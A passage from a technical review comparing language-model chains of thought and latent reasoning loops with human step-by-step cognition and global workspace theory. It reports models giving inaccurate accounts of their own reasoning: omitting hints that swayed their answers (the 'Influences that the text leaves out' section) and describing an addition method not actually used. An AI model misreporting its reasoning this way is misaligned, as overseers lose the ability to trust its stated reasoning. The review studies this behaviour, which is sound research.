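| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Wrong steps did more damage to Gemma's and Llama's answers on tasks that were harder for the model. Part of the difference could come from the type of edit, since the wrong steps had altered numbers in the school math problems and false statements in the other tasks. But altered numbers misled Gemma on 64.5 percent of trials with long arithmetic problems.

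A model working at its limit may go wrong after any disturbance, so a wrong answer to a hard problem doesn't have to come from the altered step. But if any disturbance were enough, false statements should have misled Gemma about as often as altered numbers did. In Jia and Mu's data, false statements misled it on only 18.6 percent of trials on the same long arithmetic problems, so Gemma seems to have calculated with the wrong numbers.

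Jia and Mu call the chains on easy tasks "decorative", a stronger claim than their experiment supports. On school math, Gemma silently returned to the right answer in 94.5 percent of cases after they altered a step in its chain. This shows that Gemma could do without the original step, but it may still use that step when nobody alters it.

The DeepSeek model, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, resisted errors on all three tasks. Jia and Mu attribute this to a stronger tendency to check, though the evidence is thinner, with 1,603 continuations compared with 21,238 for Gemma. If they are right, a reasoning model will often appear to ignore its text when it is actually checking each step against the question, so the test becomes less informative as models get better at catching mistakes.

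Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used a different method that avoids showing the model a visible mistake. They gave small Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented names and asked them to follow two to six links, writing down each name on the way. They also ran the task with one fact changed, so that the model wrote a different name at one step, and copied the internal vectors from that name into the original run. The text still showed the old name, but from the chosen layer upwards its vectors represented the new one. This resembles the swap of "spider" for "ant", except that here the model had written down the intermediate result.

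A swap counted as a success only if the model gave the answer that the new name leads to. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 76.9 percent of swaps succeeded, compared with about 11 percent when the researchers put the same vectors at a random position. Swapping the fact in the prompt succeeded 83 percent of the time, so the written step had nearly as much influence as that fact. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, which suggests that information from the written name reaches later positions in the early and middle layers.

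Editing the text instead of the vectors redirected 88.2 percent of answers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their written steps. However, their vector swap began at layer 8, and the layers below it could still use the old name, so the vector method may understate that reliance. Either way, most of the written steps in this task affected the answers.

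Difficulty does not always increase a model's reliance on the text. In the smaller model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the success rate under the vector swap fell from 68 percent with two links to 30 percent with six. Harder problems increase the need for written steps, but a weak model may not be able to use them.

### Sentences that steer the rest

Reasoning models write far longer chains than those Lanham and colleagues tested, and some sentences matter more than others. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 solutions to hard math problems by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

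To measure a sentence's importance, they had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first group they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. If p′(a) is the share of these that end in answer a, and p(a) is the share when the original sentence stays, then

importance = Σ_a p′(a) log(p′(a)/p(a))

The importance is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers. In an invented example, the right answer appears 30 percent of the time without the sentence and 90 percent with it, and the model otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The importance is then about 1.03.

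Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step scored highest, and calculations scored low. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. It calculated 419,430 and found that this takes 19 bits. It noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked its work and explained that leading zeros don't count.

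Calculations can score low even when the model uses their results. Once the model has decided to convert the number, it will almost certainly arrive at 419,430, so replacing one sentence of the calculation rarely changes the outcome. When Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations shifted the answers most. The plan selects the next operation, much as a router does, and the calculations supply the values.

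Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones. In another test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. In the base-16 problem, this test linked sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the answer of 20, to sentence 66, where it explains the error. So a written step can affect the reasoning long after the model has moved on to something else.

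The methods agree only loosely. The average correlation was 0.22 between a sentence's importance and the attention it received from those heads, and 0.20 between the effects of blocking and the effects of resampling. Blocking attention also creates conditions that never occur in normal use. The resampling results are the most convincing because the model writes every continuation itself.

### Filler tokens in newer models

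Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler tokens, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) noted the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, but cautioned that larger models might still benefit.

The warning was justified, because meaningless filler tokens do improve some models' answers. When Greenblatt made Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition math problems immediately, placing a meaningless count ("1 2 3 …") before the answer raised its accuracy from 45 to 51 percent, according to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Gemini 3 Pro gained more on his three-hop questions. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 18 percent without filler to 34 percent after 300 counting tokens. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models on three synthetic tasks,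 and many improved with filler, by up to 13 percentage points.

Filler cannot lengthen the chain of operations, because it returns no result to the bottom layer. It only adds positions where the model can work in parallel, for instance by looking up several facts before the last position combines them. Or the filler may help by changing how the model interprets the prompt. *Reading Between the Dots* found that accuracy rises with the amount of filler up to a point, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions. But Baherwani and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the filler tokens and the model, which is harder to explain if only the number of positions matters.

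Some of the benefit of an ordinary chain of thought may therefore come from its length and not from what it says.

### Training on the wrong traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of the steps matters during training. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each path, the training text contained a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always explores next the square n with the lowest value of

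f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance from the start and h(n) an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The trace lists every square that A* considers, so a program can check each line, which is impossible for reasoning in ordinary prose.

The researchers then paired each maze with the trace of a different maze and trained new models on these mismatched pairs. On new mazes of the same type, models trained on paths alone found a valid path 10 percent of the time. Correct traces raised this to 79.9 percent and mismatched traces to 83.3 percent. On a second, more cave-like type of maze, the success rate was 89.1 percent with mismatched traces and 56.2 percent with correct ones. Fine-tuning a general model, Qwen3 8B, gave largely similar results.

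Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee correct steps. Reinforcement learning on the cave-like mazes raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

Training a model on traces that don't match their mazes doesn't teach it to write about the maze it is given, so it has to find the path some other way, and its trace can act only as a kind of filler. This is good evidence that written steps can help without meaning anything, but it doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores the traces it writes. To test that, someone would have to alter a line of such a model's trace and see whether the path changes.

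The measure of validity is also very strict, because a single wrong line makes the whole trace invalid, even if the rest is correct. For the hardest mazes in one experiment, with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8 percent of correct solutions had a valid trace. At about five tokens per line, such a trace has around 850 lines. If errors are independent, a validity of 51.8 percent means the model gets about 99.9 percent of the lines right.

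### Influences that the text leaves out

To test for omissions, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether this influence appears in its chain of thought.

Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not necessarily a complete account of what influenced the answer.

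Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. How a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mention such hints far more often than non-reasoning models do.

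The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A model that doesn't mention a hint may still depend on its written argument. For example, a hint that points to C may lead the model to write a plausible case for C, and that case may then lead it to choose C. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests for this by taking chains of thought that leave out the hint and replacing each one with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain helped produce the original answer, even though it was incomplete.

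Both tests treat the chain as a whole. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that they can show that a chain produces the answer or omits an influence, but not how much the model relies on each step. To establish chaining, researchers need to alter individual steps.

### What people can report about their own steps

People also report some parts of their thinking much better than others. Dehaene and Naccache, citing work by Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, write that genuine introspection exists but is largely limited to slow serial computations. In the digit task, a person can report the 6 but not how she got it from the 4.

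People are also poor at identifying what influenced them. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose one of two pictures, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other. Many don't notice and explain why they prefer the picture they had rejected.

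The shoppers resemble a model that follows a hint and then gives other reasons. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison for the steps themselves. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 within a single pass. One pathway estimates the sum while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

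Dehaene and Naccache compare this mismatch to the one between how people act and how they think they act, though they consider the evidence for models still insufficient. The model describes steps it did not carry out, which differs from a person being unable to say how 4 became 6. It probably learned the description from texts that explain addition.

When the model writes "carry the 1" after the answer, it is describing how it reached that answer, and in this case the description is false. If it writes the phrase before the answer, later passes can read the 1 and add it to the tens. An experimenter could test this by changing the 1 to a 2 and seeing whether the answer becomes 105.

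## Loops that pass vectors instead of words

Several designs feed a vector back into the network where an ordinary model would feed back a word. This brings them closer to the loops that, according to Dehaene and Naccache, keep the content of the brain's workspace active. It also means the model never has to commit to a single result, such as 6.

### Feeding the last vector back in

Hao and colleagues introduced the best-known design, Coconut, in 2024. Let h_t be the vector that leaves the last layer at position t. An ordinary model uses h_t to choose a token and then looks up the input vector E that belongs to that token. Coconut skips the choice:

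Ordinary model: x_t+1 = E(token chosen from h_t)

Coconut: x_t+1 = h_t

The model can take several such steps before it goes back to writing words. This adds no more depth than writing the same number of tokens, because in both cases the next pass starts at the bottom layer. But each step can carry more information to the next pass than a token can. If the model is unsure whether a sum is 6 or 7, it could pass on a mixture of their embeddings, such as 0.6 E(6) + 0.4 E(7), instead of choosing one. If a later clue shows that the sum is odd, the 7 is still available.

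Whether the mixture is useful depends on the next operation. A linear operation f would carry both options forward, since f(0.6a + 0.4b) = 0.6 f(a) + 0.4 f(b). A language model's layers are not linear, so they might treat the mixture as something other than 6 or 7. Training has to teach them to keep the two options distinct.

That training is difficult. According to Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, the original Coconut did slightly worse than an ordinary model but needed fewer tokens per answer. They also tried the idea themselves. They fine-tuned four models on 128,000 worked math problems, and in one version the model fed back 16 vectors after reading the question. In another version it received 16 pause tokens, a kind of filler, in the same place. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each version solved:

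| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With pause tokens | With fed-back vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 53.8 | 52.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.8 | 30.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.8 | 48.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 69.2 | 4.0 |

Pause tokens made little difference, so the damage came from the vectors themselves rather than the extra positions. A plausible reason is that the last layer produces vectors suited to choosing a word, while the bottom layer has only ever received the input vectors of words. The comparison is a little unfair to Coconut, because the models had only one pass through the training data to adapt to the new kind of input. The vectors were also added to the usual fine-tuning on written solutions, so the experiment does not test whether vectors can replace written steps.

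### Running the same layers again

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped language models, put the loop inside the network. Before each token, they run one block of layers several times. In a common layout, a few opening layers turn the text into vectors e, a shared block R updates a state s, and a few closing layers turn the final state into a prediction:

s_i+1 = R(s_i, e)

If the three parts have 4, 8 and 4 layers, the longest route is 16 steps with one loop and 72 with eight, for the same number of parameters. Looping also removes the problem of layer order, because a comparison circuit below the addition circuit can use the 6 in the second loop. The model also would not have to store the capital of Texas twice.

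Geiping and colleagues' Huginn and the Ouro models, both from 2025, learned to loop during pretraining, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes how users can vary the number of loops afterwards. The Ouro paper, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, compares small models that loop two, four or eight times with standard transformers that instead have two, four or eight times as many layers. Average benchmark scores generally rose with the number of loops, though not always for the looped models with 778 million and 1.364 billion parameters.

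Looping saves parameters but not computation. During training, the error signal has to travel back through every loop, which takes memory and can make training unstable. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a report that training a recurrent model can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size.

Much of the work from 2026 aims to reduce these problems. *Loop the Loopies!* lists LoopUS, which converts a finished model into a looped one; Hyperloop, which repeats only a middle block; and Parcae, which constrains how the state can change from loop to loop. In *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), units called reasoners repeatedly retrieve from a shared memory of knowledge vectors, refine their states, and then write several tokens in parallel. This differs from querying modules in succession, because the reasoners read from a store of knowledge and do not pass new results between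 processors.

### New steps or a better guess

A looped model might carry out one step of a chain in each loop, or it might form a rough answer in the first loop and improve it in the later ones. Some models are designed to improve an answer this way. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes the Tiny Reasoning Model, a small network for puzzles that keeps a current answer alongside its reasoning state and revises both. Another design, FPRM, stops looping once its state no longer changes.

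If loops perform reasoning steps, longer chains of steps should need more loops. *SanSi* (2026) tested a looped model on generated puzzles that take exactly k dependent steps, padded with k irrelevant ones. The model was trained on puzzles of up to 8 steps and tested on puzzles of up to 16. Its score was the largest k for which it got at least 75 percent of puzzles right at that k and every smaller k. On liar chains, which are puzzles about who is telling the truth, the model scored 3 after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four.

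The most telling results are at depths 9 to 16, which never occurred in training. Accuracy there was at chance, 49.9 percent, after one loop and rose to 72.6 percent after eight. A model that only refines its first guess needs that guess to be better than chance, and SanSi's was not. If SanSi guesses whenever it fails to solve a puzzle, it solved about 45 percent of these puzzles after eight loops. Qwen3.5-4B, a single-pass model with three times as many parameters, handled only depth 3 after the same training. It was still at chance on the unseen depths after four times as much training.

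Liar chains may allow a shortcut, though. If each speaker either vouches for the previous one or calls them a liar, the answer depends only on whether the number of accusations is odd or even, and layers can count in parallel. The other task, object swaps, is closer to the shuffled cups because the order of the moves matters. SanSi gained more slowly there, reaching depth 2 after one loop and depth 9 after eight. That is an average of one more swap per extra loop, about what we would expect if each loop performs one step, but two measurements are weak evidence.

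Evidence for the other view comes from inside the models. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in many looped models each layer settles into its own fixed point. Layer 3 then produces the same vector in every loop, and so does layer 4, although the two vectors differ. If the distance to the fixed point halves with each loop, only about 3 percent of it is left after five loops, and further loops barely change the vectors. Blayney and colleagues also found that each loop tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary forward pass.

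The two findings are compatible if a model's state keeps changing while it works through the steps and then settles. But settling limits what extra loops can add, and *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the benefit of extra loops at test time is unreliable, especially in Ouro. Training on puzzles of known depth may have taught SanSi to keep changing its state, and training on ordinary text does less to encourage this.

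A fixed point resembles the self-sustaining activity that workspace theory requires. But to chain operations, a system must also release the 6 when the comparison produces "larger". The simulated workspaces had a router to handle holding and releasing, whereas a looped model has to learn both within one block of layers.

The loops are also hard to inspect. Anyone can read a written 6, but the state after the third loop is a list of numbers. Loop counts and accuracy aren't enough to show that this state contains an intermediate result. Researchers would have to decode the result and swap it for another, as they did with the spider and the ant.

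### Workspaces built into language models

Some researchers build a workspace into the network instead of hoping that a loop will come to act as one. In an early example, Goyal and colleagues (2022) gave a transformer a few shared memory slots. Input positions compete to write to the slots, and every position then reads the slots' contents. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, this improved performance on visual reasoning tasks.

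Oomerjee and colleagues work with the keys and values that a language model stores for attention. Whenever the model finishes a line of its reasoning, a small extra transformer rewrites the stored entries for that line, along with the 32 earlier entries that the line attended to most:

k ← k + σ(g) Δk

v ← v + σ(g) Δv

Here Δk and Δv are the proposed changes, and σ(g) is a learned gate between 0 and 1. Ordinary attention never changes what is stored at an earlier position. With the rewriting, a result on line 5 can change what later lines retrieve from line 2. In practice the values change and the keys hardly do, so the model changes the information stored at a position but barely changes how later positions locate it.

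The rewriting raised GSM8K scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning in all four models. Extra training doesn't explain the whole gain. When both versions of the 1B model trained for the same number of rounds, the rewriting version usually scored higher on GSM8K and three other tests, though it tended to score lower on MATH, a harder set of problems.

Fountas and other colleagues went further in 2026 with the Global Key-Value Workspace, which they built into pretrained language models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes components of the stored keys and values as the candidates for entry. The method selects some of them, writes them to the workspace and broadcasts the result back to all components, including those it didn't select. This improved reasoning, and selecting fewer components kept much of the benefit of a full broadcast but used less compute.

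If a full broadcast works at least as well, as in that last result, limiting the workspace saves computation without improving the reasoning. Results from the rewriting model also suggest this. When Oomerjee and colleagues varied the number of recalled entries from 16 to 256, GSM8K accuracy stayed between 32.1 and 33.4 percent, and MATH accuracy was slightly higher with the larger numbers. Butlin and colleagues give saving resources as one reason for a narrow channel, but workspace theorists usually want the limit to do more than that.

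He and Wu built their small language model, AFGW, so that they could trace every route between its modules. It has 6.9 million parameters and four modules, and it goes through four rounds of exchange for each token. In every round each module e writes a packet p_e, and all modules receive a weighted mixture of the packets:

b = Σ_e π_e p_e

The weights π_e come from a learned competition, which also includes an empty option. In the next round, the mixture influences what each module looks up in its own memory, so one module's result can determine another's query.

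The model learned only from final answers, yet it got 98 percent of new two-step questions right. Switching off the workspace lowered its accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions and by at most 2.3 points on questions that a single module could answer. In a variant with three receiving modules, which held information about people's locations, colours and access rights, transplanting one packet made all three give the appropriate new answer in 84 percent of cases. This directly demonstrates broadcast, though only in a world of four people and four places.

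The competition mattered less than the theory would suggest. He and Wu also trained models in which each of the four modules and the empty option had a fixed weight of one fifth, so nothing competed, and the receivers still used the broadcast. Receivers can apparently use a mixture of all four modules' outputs, but they might not be able to use a mixture of hundreds.

Some designs inspired by global workspace theory do not address chaining. One is MANAR (Jahshan, 2026), a replacement for attention whose computation grows in proportion to input length. It did well on the language test GLUE, scoring 85.1, and on ImageNet, where it recognised 83.9 percent of the images, but neither test requires a long series of dependent steps.

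### Symbols as a bottleneck

None of these workspaces rounds its content to a symbol, whereas Dehaene thinks that human thought depends on symbols. Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose in *Symbols and mental programs* (2022) that people have several internal languages, for domains such as mathematics, music and shape. Each has a small set of discrete symbols, which combine into programs that can contain other programs. A symbol in this sense belongs to a system. For example, someone who manipulates "2 + 1 = 3" can predict what happens when one object joins two others.

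Their evidence includes a study in which children and adults had to remember the order in which eight locations on an octagon lit up. Eight is more than spatial working memory usually holds, and people made errors on over half of the irregular sequences. They did much better when the locations traced squares or a zigzag. A person can store two squares as a short program, "repeat twice: four times, turn by 90 degrees", and the length of the shortest program for a sequence predicted how hard it was to remember. Preschoolers and Amazonian adults with little schooling also used these regularities.

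The proposal is relevant to chaining because an expression formed in one internal language can serve as a building block in the same language or another. Something that is partly 6 and partly 7 is hard to reuse this way. But the octagon experiments concern how people store a pattern and do not show that the brain rounds every intermediate result before passing it on.

Rounding after each step keeps small errors from accumulating. Suppose the results are whole numbers and every step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 50 steps without rounding, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √50, or about 0.7, and the nearest whole number is correct only 52 percent of the time. With rounding after each step, only about 3 chains in 100,000 go wrong. But rounding makes results worse when the evidence itself leaves the answer uncertain. If the evidence favours 6 over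 7 by 60 to 40, committing to 6 immediately is wrong 40 percent of the time, and keeping both options open is better as long as more evidence is coming.

So far, short chains seem to work without symbols. He and Wu's modules pass on a blend of packets, and the 2025 router model passed unrounded vectors through up to nine increments. The spiking network that completed 50 additions restored its symbol at every step, but it was not compared with a version that lacked this restoration. The most successful add-on to a language model in Oomerjee and colleagues' comparison also kept the written steps and changed only the vectors stored beside them.

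A loop can get discreteness without words if it has several separate fixed points. It then pulls nearby states to the same point, which removes small errors much as rounding does. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* describes one such model, EqR, whose stable states correspond to solutions. But EqR settles on the solution to the whole problem, while a chain needs to settle on each intermediate result and then move on to the next.

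Researchers could test the value of a bottleneck by training the same looped model twice, once without rounding and once with its state rounded to the nearest of a fixed set of symbols after every loop. If rounding mainly removes noise, the rounded model's advantage should grow with the length of the chain. If rounding does more harm by making the model commit too early, the rounded model should do worse than the other on puzzles where a late clue overturns an early one.

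## Step cost, interference and capacity in people and models

Psychologists inferred the steps of human calculation mostly from their effects on performance, such as slower responses or errors on incongruent trials. Researchers can take similar measurements on language models. If models chain operations as people do, their performance should worsen as chains get longer, and two demanding tasks should interfere with each other.

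### Tokens and response times

The time a model takes to solve a problem depends on its hardware, so researchers usually count the tokens in its chain of thought instead. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same set of problems, covering seven types. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models, and ARC was the most demanding. In ARC, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

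The number of tokens that DeepSeek-R1 wrote predicted how long people took. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report correlations of 0.97 across the seven tasks and 0.57 on average within a task. The higher figure is less informative because it comes from only seven averages, and almost any measure of overall demand would put arithmetic near one end and ARC near the other. The correlation of 0.57 means that among problems of the same kind, token counts and response times share about a third of their variance.

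Model token counts could track people's response times partly because a longer problem takes people longer to read and may lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between item length and people's response times. After the researchers removed the influence of length from both measures, GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still predicted response times.

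Hu and Wang repeated six of the seven tasks with GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version, GPT-OSS-20B. Correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the correlation across tasks was about 0.89. The most demanding of the six tasks was judging causes in short vignettes, labelled "intuitive reasoning" in the study. An intuitive judgement seems unlikely to take more steps than a syllogism, so reading may explain part of the pattern across tasks.

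### Steps or general difficulty

Arithmetic allows a more direct test, because researchers can add a step. Hu and Wang made problems harder by using subtraction instead of addition, requiring a carry, adding a third number, or using two-digit numbers. They tested two models on problems written in digits and in words, at three settings of reasoning effort. The models produced more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. But the effort setting hardly changed how much they wrote on arithmetic, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons repeated three times.

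Adding a third number had the most consistent effect. This is a step cost, since a third number requires a second operation, although the model also has one more number to copy. The effect of carrying is harder to attribute to the length of the text. Carrying reliably slowed people when problems were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern. However, a reliable effect in only one format doesn't prove that the formats differ.

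Ivan Vankov and colleagues object that models write long chains of thought even for 2 + 2. They also found that raising the effort setting barely affected GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on five of six tasks, and concluded that the length of a chain may reflect a learned habit of wordiness. Such a habit need not lower the correlations, because researchers compute them from logarithms. If a model needs C tokens for a problem but always writes ten times as many, then log(10C) = log 10 + log C, and adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. However, researchers can't treat the number of tokens as a count of steps if the model is wordy.

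In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), researchers made a model with 1.5 billion parameters less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy. Larger and newer models may produce fewer unnecessary tokens, but a person's response time doesn't usually contain a removable surplus of this size.

Hu and Wang think that training determines how a model distributes its effort, because the correlations were nearly the same at all three effort settings. By their own criterion, this is weak evidence, since the setting barely changed the length of many chains. They cite better evidence from models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. These models still wrote long chains, but their average correlation with human response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated,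 which had been trained with reinforcement learning. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for right answers learns how much writing each problem needs, while a model trained by imitation mainly learns the style.

Even a strong correlation doesn't show that people and models use the same mechanism. Marin Dujmović makes this point by comparing a bird with a car. De Varda and colleagues reply that the similarity is at the "rational" level, meaning that both people and models spend more effort on problems that demand more, whatever their internal mechanisms.

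Human response times also correlate with measures that involve no written steps. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation decisions, cites research on logic problems in which a model's confidence, measured as the gap in log-probability between its best and second-best answers, was higher on the problems that people answered faster. Measuring this gap requires no chain of thought, so the correlation between token counts and response times could reflect general difficulty rather than the number of steps.

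*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between models' token counts and human effort on invented words, though one model, o4-mini, generated more tokens for the items that took people longer. People probably judge invented words by their letter patterns, without deliberate steps, so token counts may match human effort only on tasks that people also work through step by step.

A test closer to the digit task would measure the extra processing needed to pass a result from one operation to the next, which in people exceeds the extra processing usually needed to do two tasks. A model would carry out the same two operations twice, once with the second using the first's result and once with the two unrelated. If the model wrote no more when the operations were chained, it would lack one of the clearest signs of chaining in people. That outcome seems likely, because a written 6 becomes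 part of the input to the next pass whether or not the model needs it.

### Counting what the J-space holds

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates that about 25 J-lens vectors are active by approximating the residual stream with a combination of such vectors. The count stops when adding another J-lens vector would improve the approximation less than adding a random direction. Dehaene and Naccache note that 25 seems high compared with the three or four items people can typically hold in working memory. But several vectors can describe one thing, as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" do when the model has just read "shark".

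To count separate ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 J-lens readouts in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at each comma. This number stayed the same as the list went on, because older words dropped out. In a single layer, one or two were present.

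With lists from a single category, by contrast, nearly all 80 words were present after the model had read only a few of them. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. So the model seems to hold a topic, which the lens displays as many words. People also remember more when they can group items, but reading a few animal names does not make them remember names they have not read.

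The figure of six words for the model and the figure of three or four items for people measure different things. Memory tests count the items a person can still report after they are gone, and the person is usually trying to remember them. The six words are those the J-lens finds active while the whole list is still available to the model, which could probably repeat far more of them if asked.

The six words also may not all be active at the same time. If depth represents time, as Dehaene and Naccache suggest, six words are active at some point during a pass, but only one or two are active at any moment. The smaller number is closer to the theory's claim that the workspace holds one content at a time, which is a stricter limit than the capacity of working memory.

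The relevant capacity for chaining is how many results a model can keep for later operations. An experimenter could ask questions that require several unrelated intermediate results in one pass, none of them given in the text, and increase the number of results until accuracy falls. Swapping each result in turn would show whether the model was using it.

### From a mixture to a choice

Ignition in the brain is abrupt, so a model with a similar workspace should turn a gradual change in its input into a sudden change inside. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a word that was partly one country and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input vector of the country's name with a mixture:

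e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

At α = 0 the word is entirely country B, and at α = 1 it is entirely country A. The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the resulting vector h lay on the line between the vectors for the two pure cases, h_B and h_A:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From about 38 percent of the model's depth onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold. The J-lens readouts also start to become meaningful at this depth. The agreement is useful evidence because the share does not depend on the J-lens.

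An average share of 0.5 could mean that every sentence produces an even mixture, or that half the sentences produce one country and half the other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at each sentence separately, using the most ambiguous mixture for each pair. In the early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the J-space part of the vector was usually close to one country or the other, while the rest of the vector was often still in between. The rest moved close to one country a little deeper in the model.

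Dehaene and Naccache had asked for an experiment of this kind in an early draft of their commentary, and they accept that the country experiment shows an all-or-none representation. But they had proposed varying the strength of a single stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, to test whether it enters the J-space at all. The country experiment always provides something to represent and tests only which of two candidates is represented.

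A sharp choice also doesn't require the self-sustaining loops that the theory assumes. Suppose each layer passes its output only forward and makes a modest change, raising the odds between two countries to the power of 1.3. A 60-to-40 mixture starts with odds of 1.5 to 1. After ten layers, the exponent is 1.3^10, or about 13.8, and the odds are about 270 to 1.

The result still matters for chaining because Dehaene thinks this kind of rounding, from a mixture to a definite choice, keeps long calculations accurate. However, Gurnee and colleagues mixed two words in the input, not two results the model had computed. Researchers could test whether a model rounds between steps by inserting a mixture of 21 and 22 at the depth where a sum first appears and checking whether the next operation receives one number or a blend.

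### Two silent tasks at once

Models can represent one thing while writing about another. Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy a fixed sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on two other things. These were citrus fruits and farm animals in one condition, and citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2 in the other.

Animal words and fruit words often appeared in the J-lens at the same token. Where one topic was present, the other was present 46 percent of the time, close to the 53 percent expected if the two were independent. For fruit and arithmetic, the figure was only 9 percent, against an expected 29 percent. In one example, fruit words appeared as the model wrote part of "crookedly", and the arithmetic answer, 7, appeared at the next word, "on".

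The answer to the calculation also appeared less often when the model had to think about a concept at the same time. It reached the top five J-lens readouts somewhere in the copied sentence on 72 percent of trials, compared with 95 percent when the calculation was the only silent task. Dehaene and Naccache describe this as a moderate fall in performance and a sign of limited capacity. However, these percentages measure only how often the lens showed the answer. The model never had to state the answer, so it may sometimes have worked it out without the lens showing it.

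The queue that delays people's second response arises when both tasks need a central decision. Two topics taking turns at different tokens look a little like that queue, but thinking about fruit is more like a memory load. The two topics also shared tokens easily, which fits poorly with a workspace that admits only one content at a time, unless the model had combined them into a single idea.

Two silent calculations would make a better comparison. The experimenter could make the first harder and check whether the answer to the second appears at a later token. If the model had a bottleneck like the human one, this delay should shrink as the instructions for the two calculations move further apart in the text.

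### Whether the second operation starts too early

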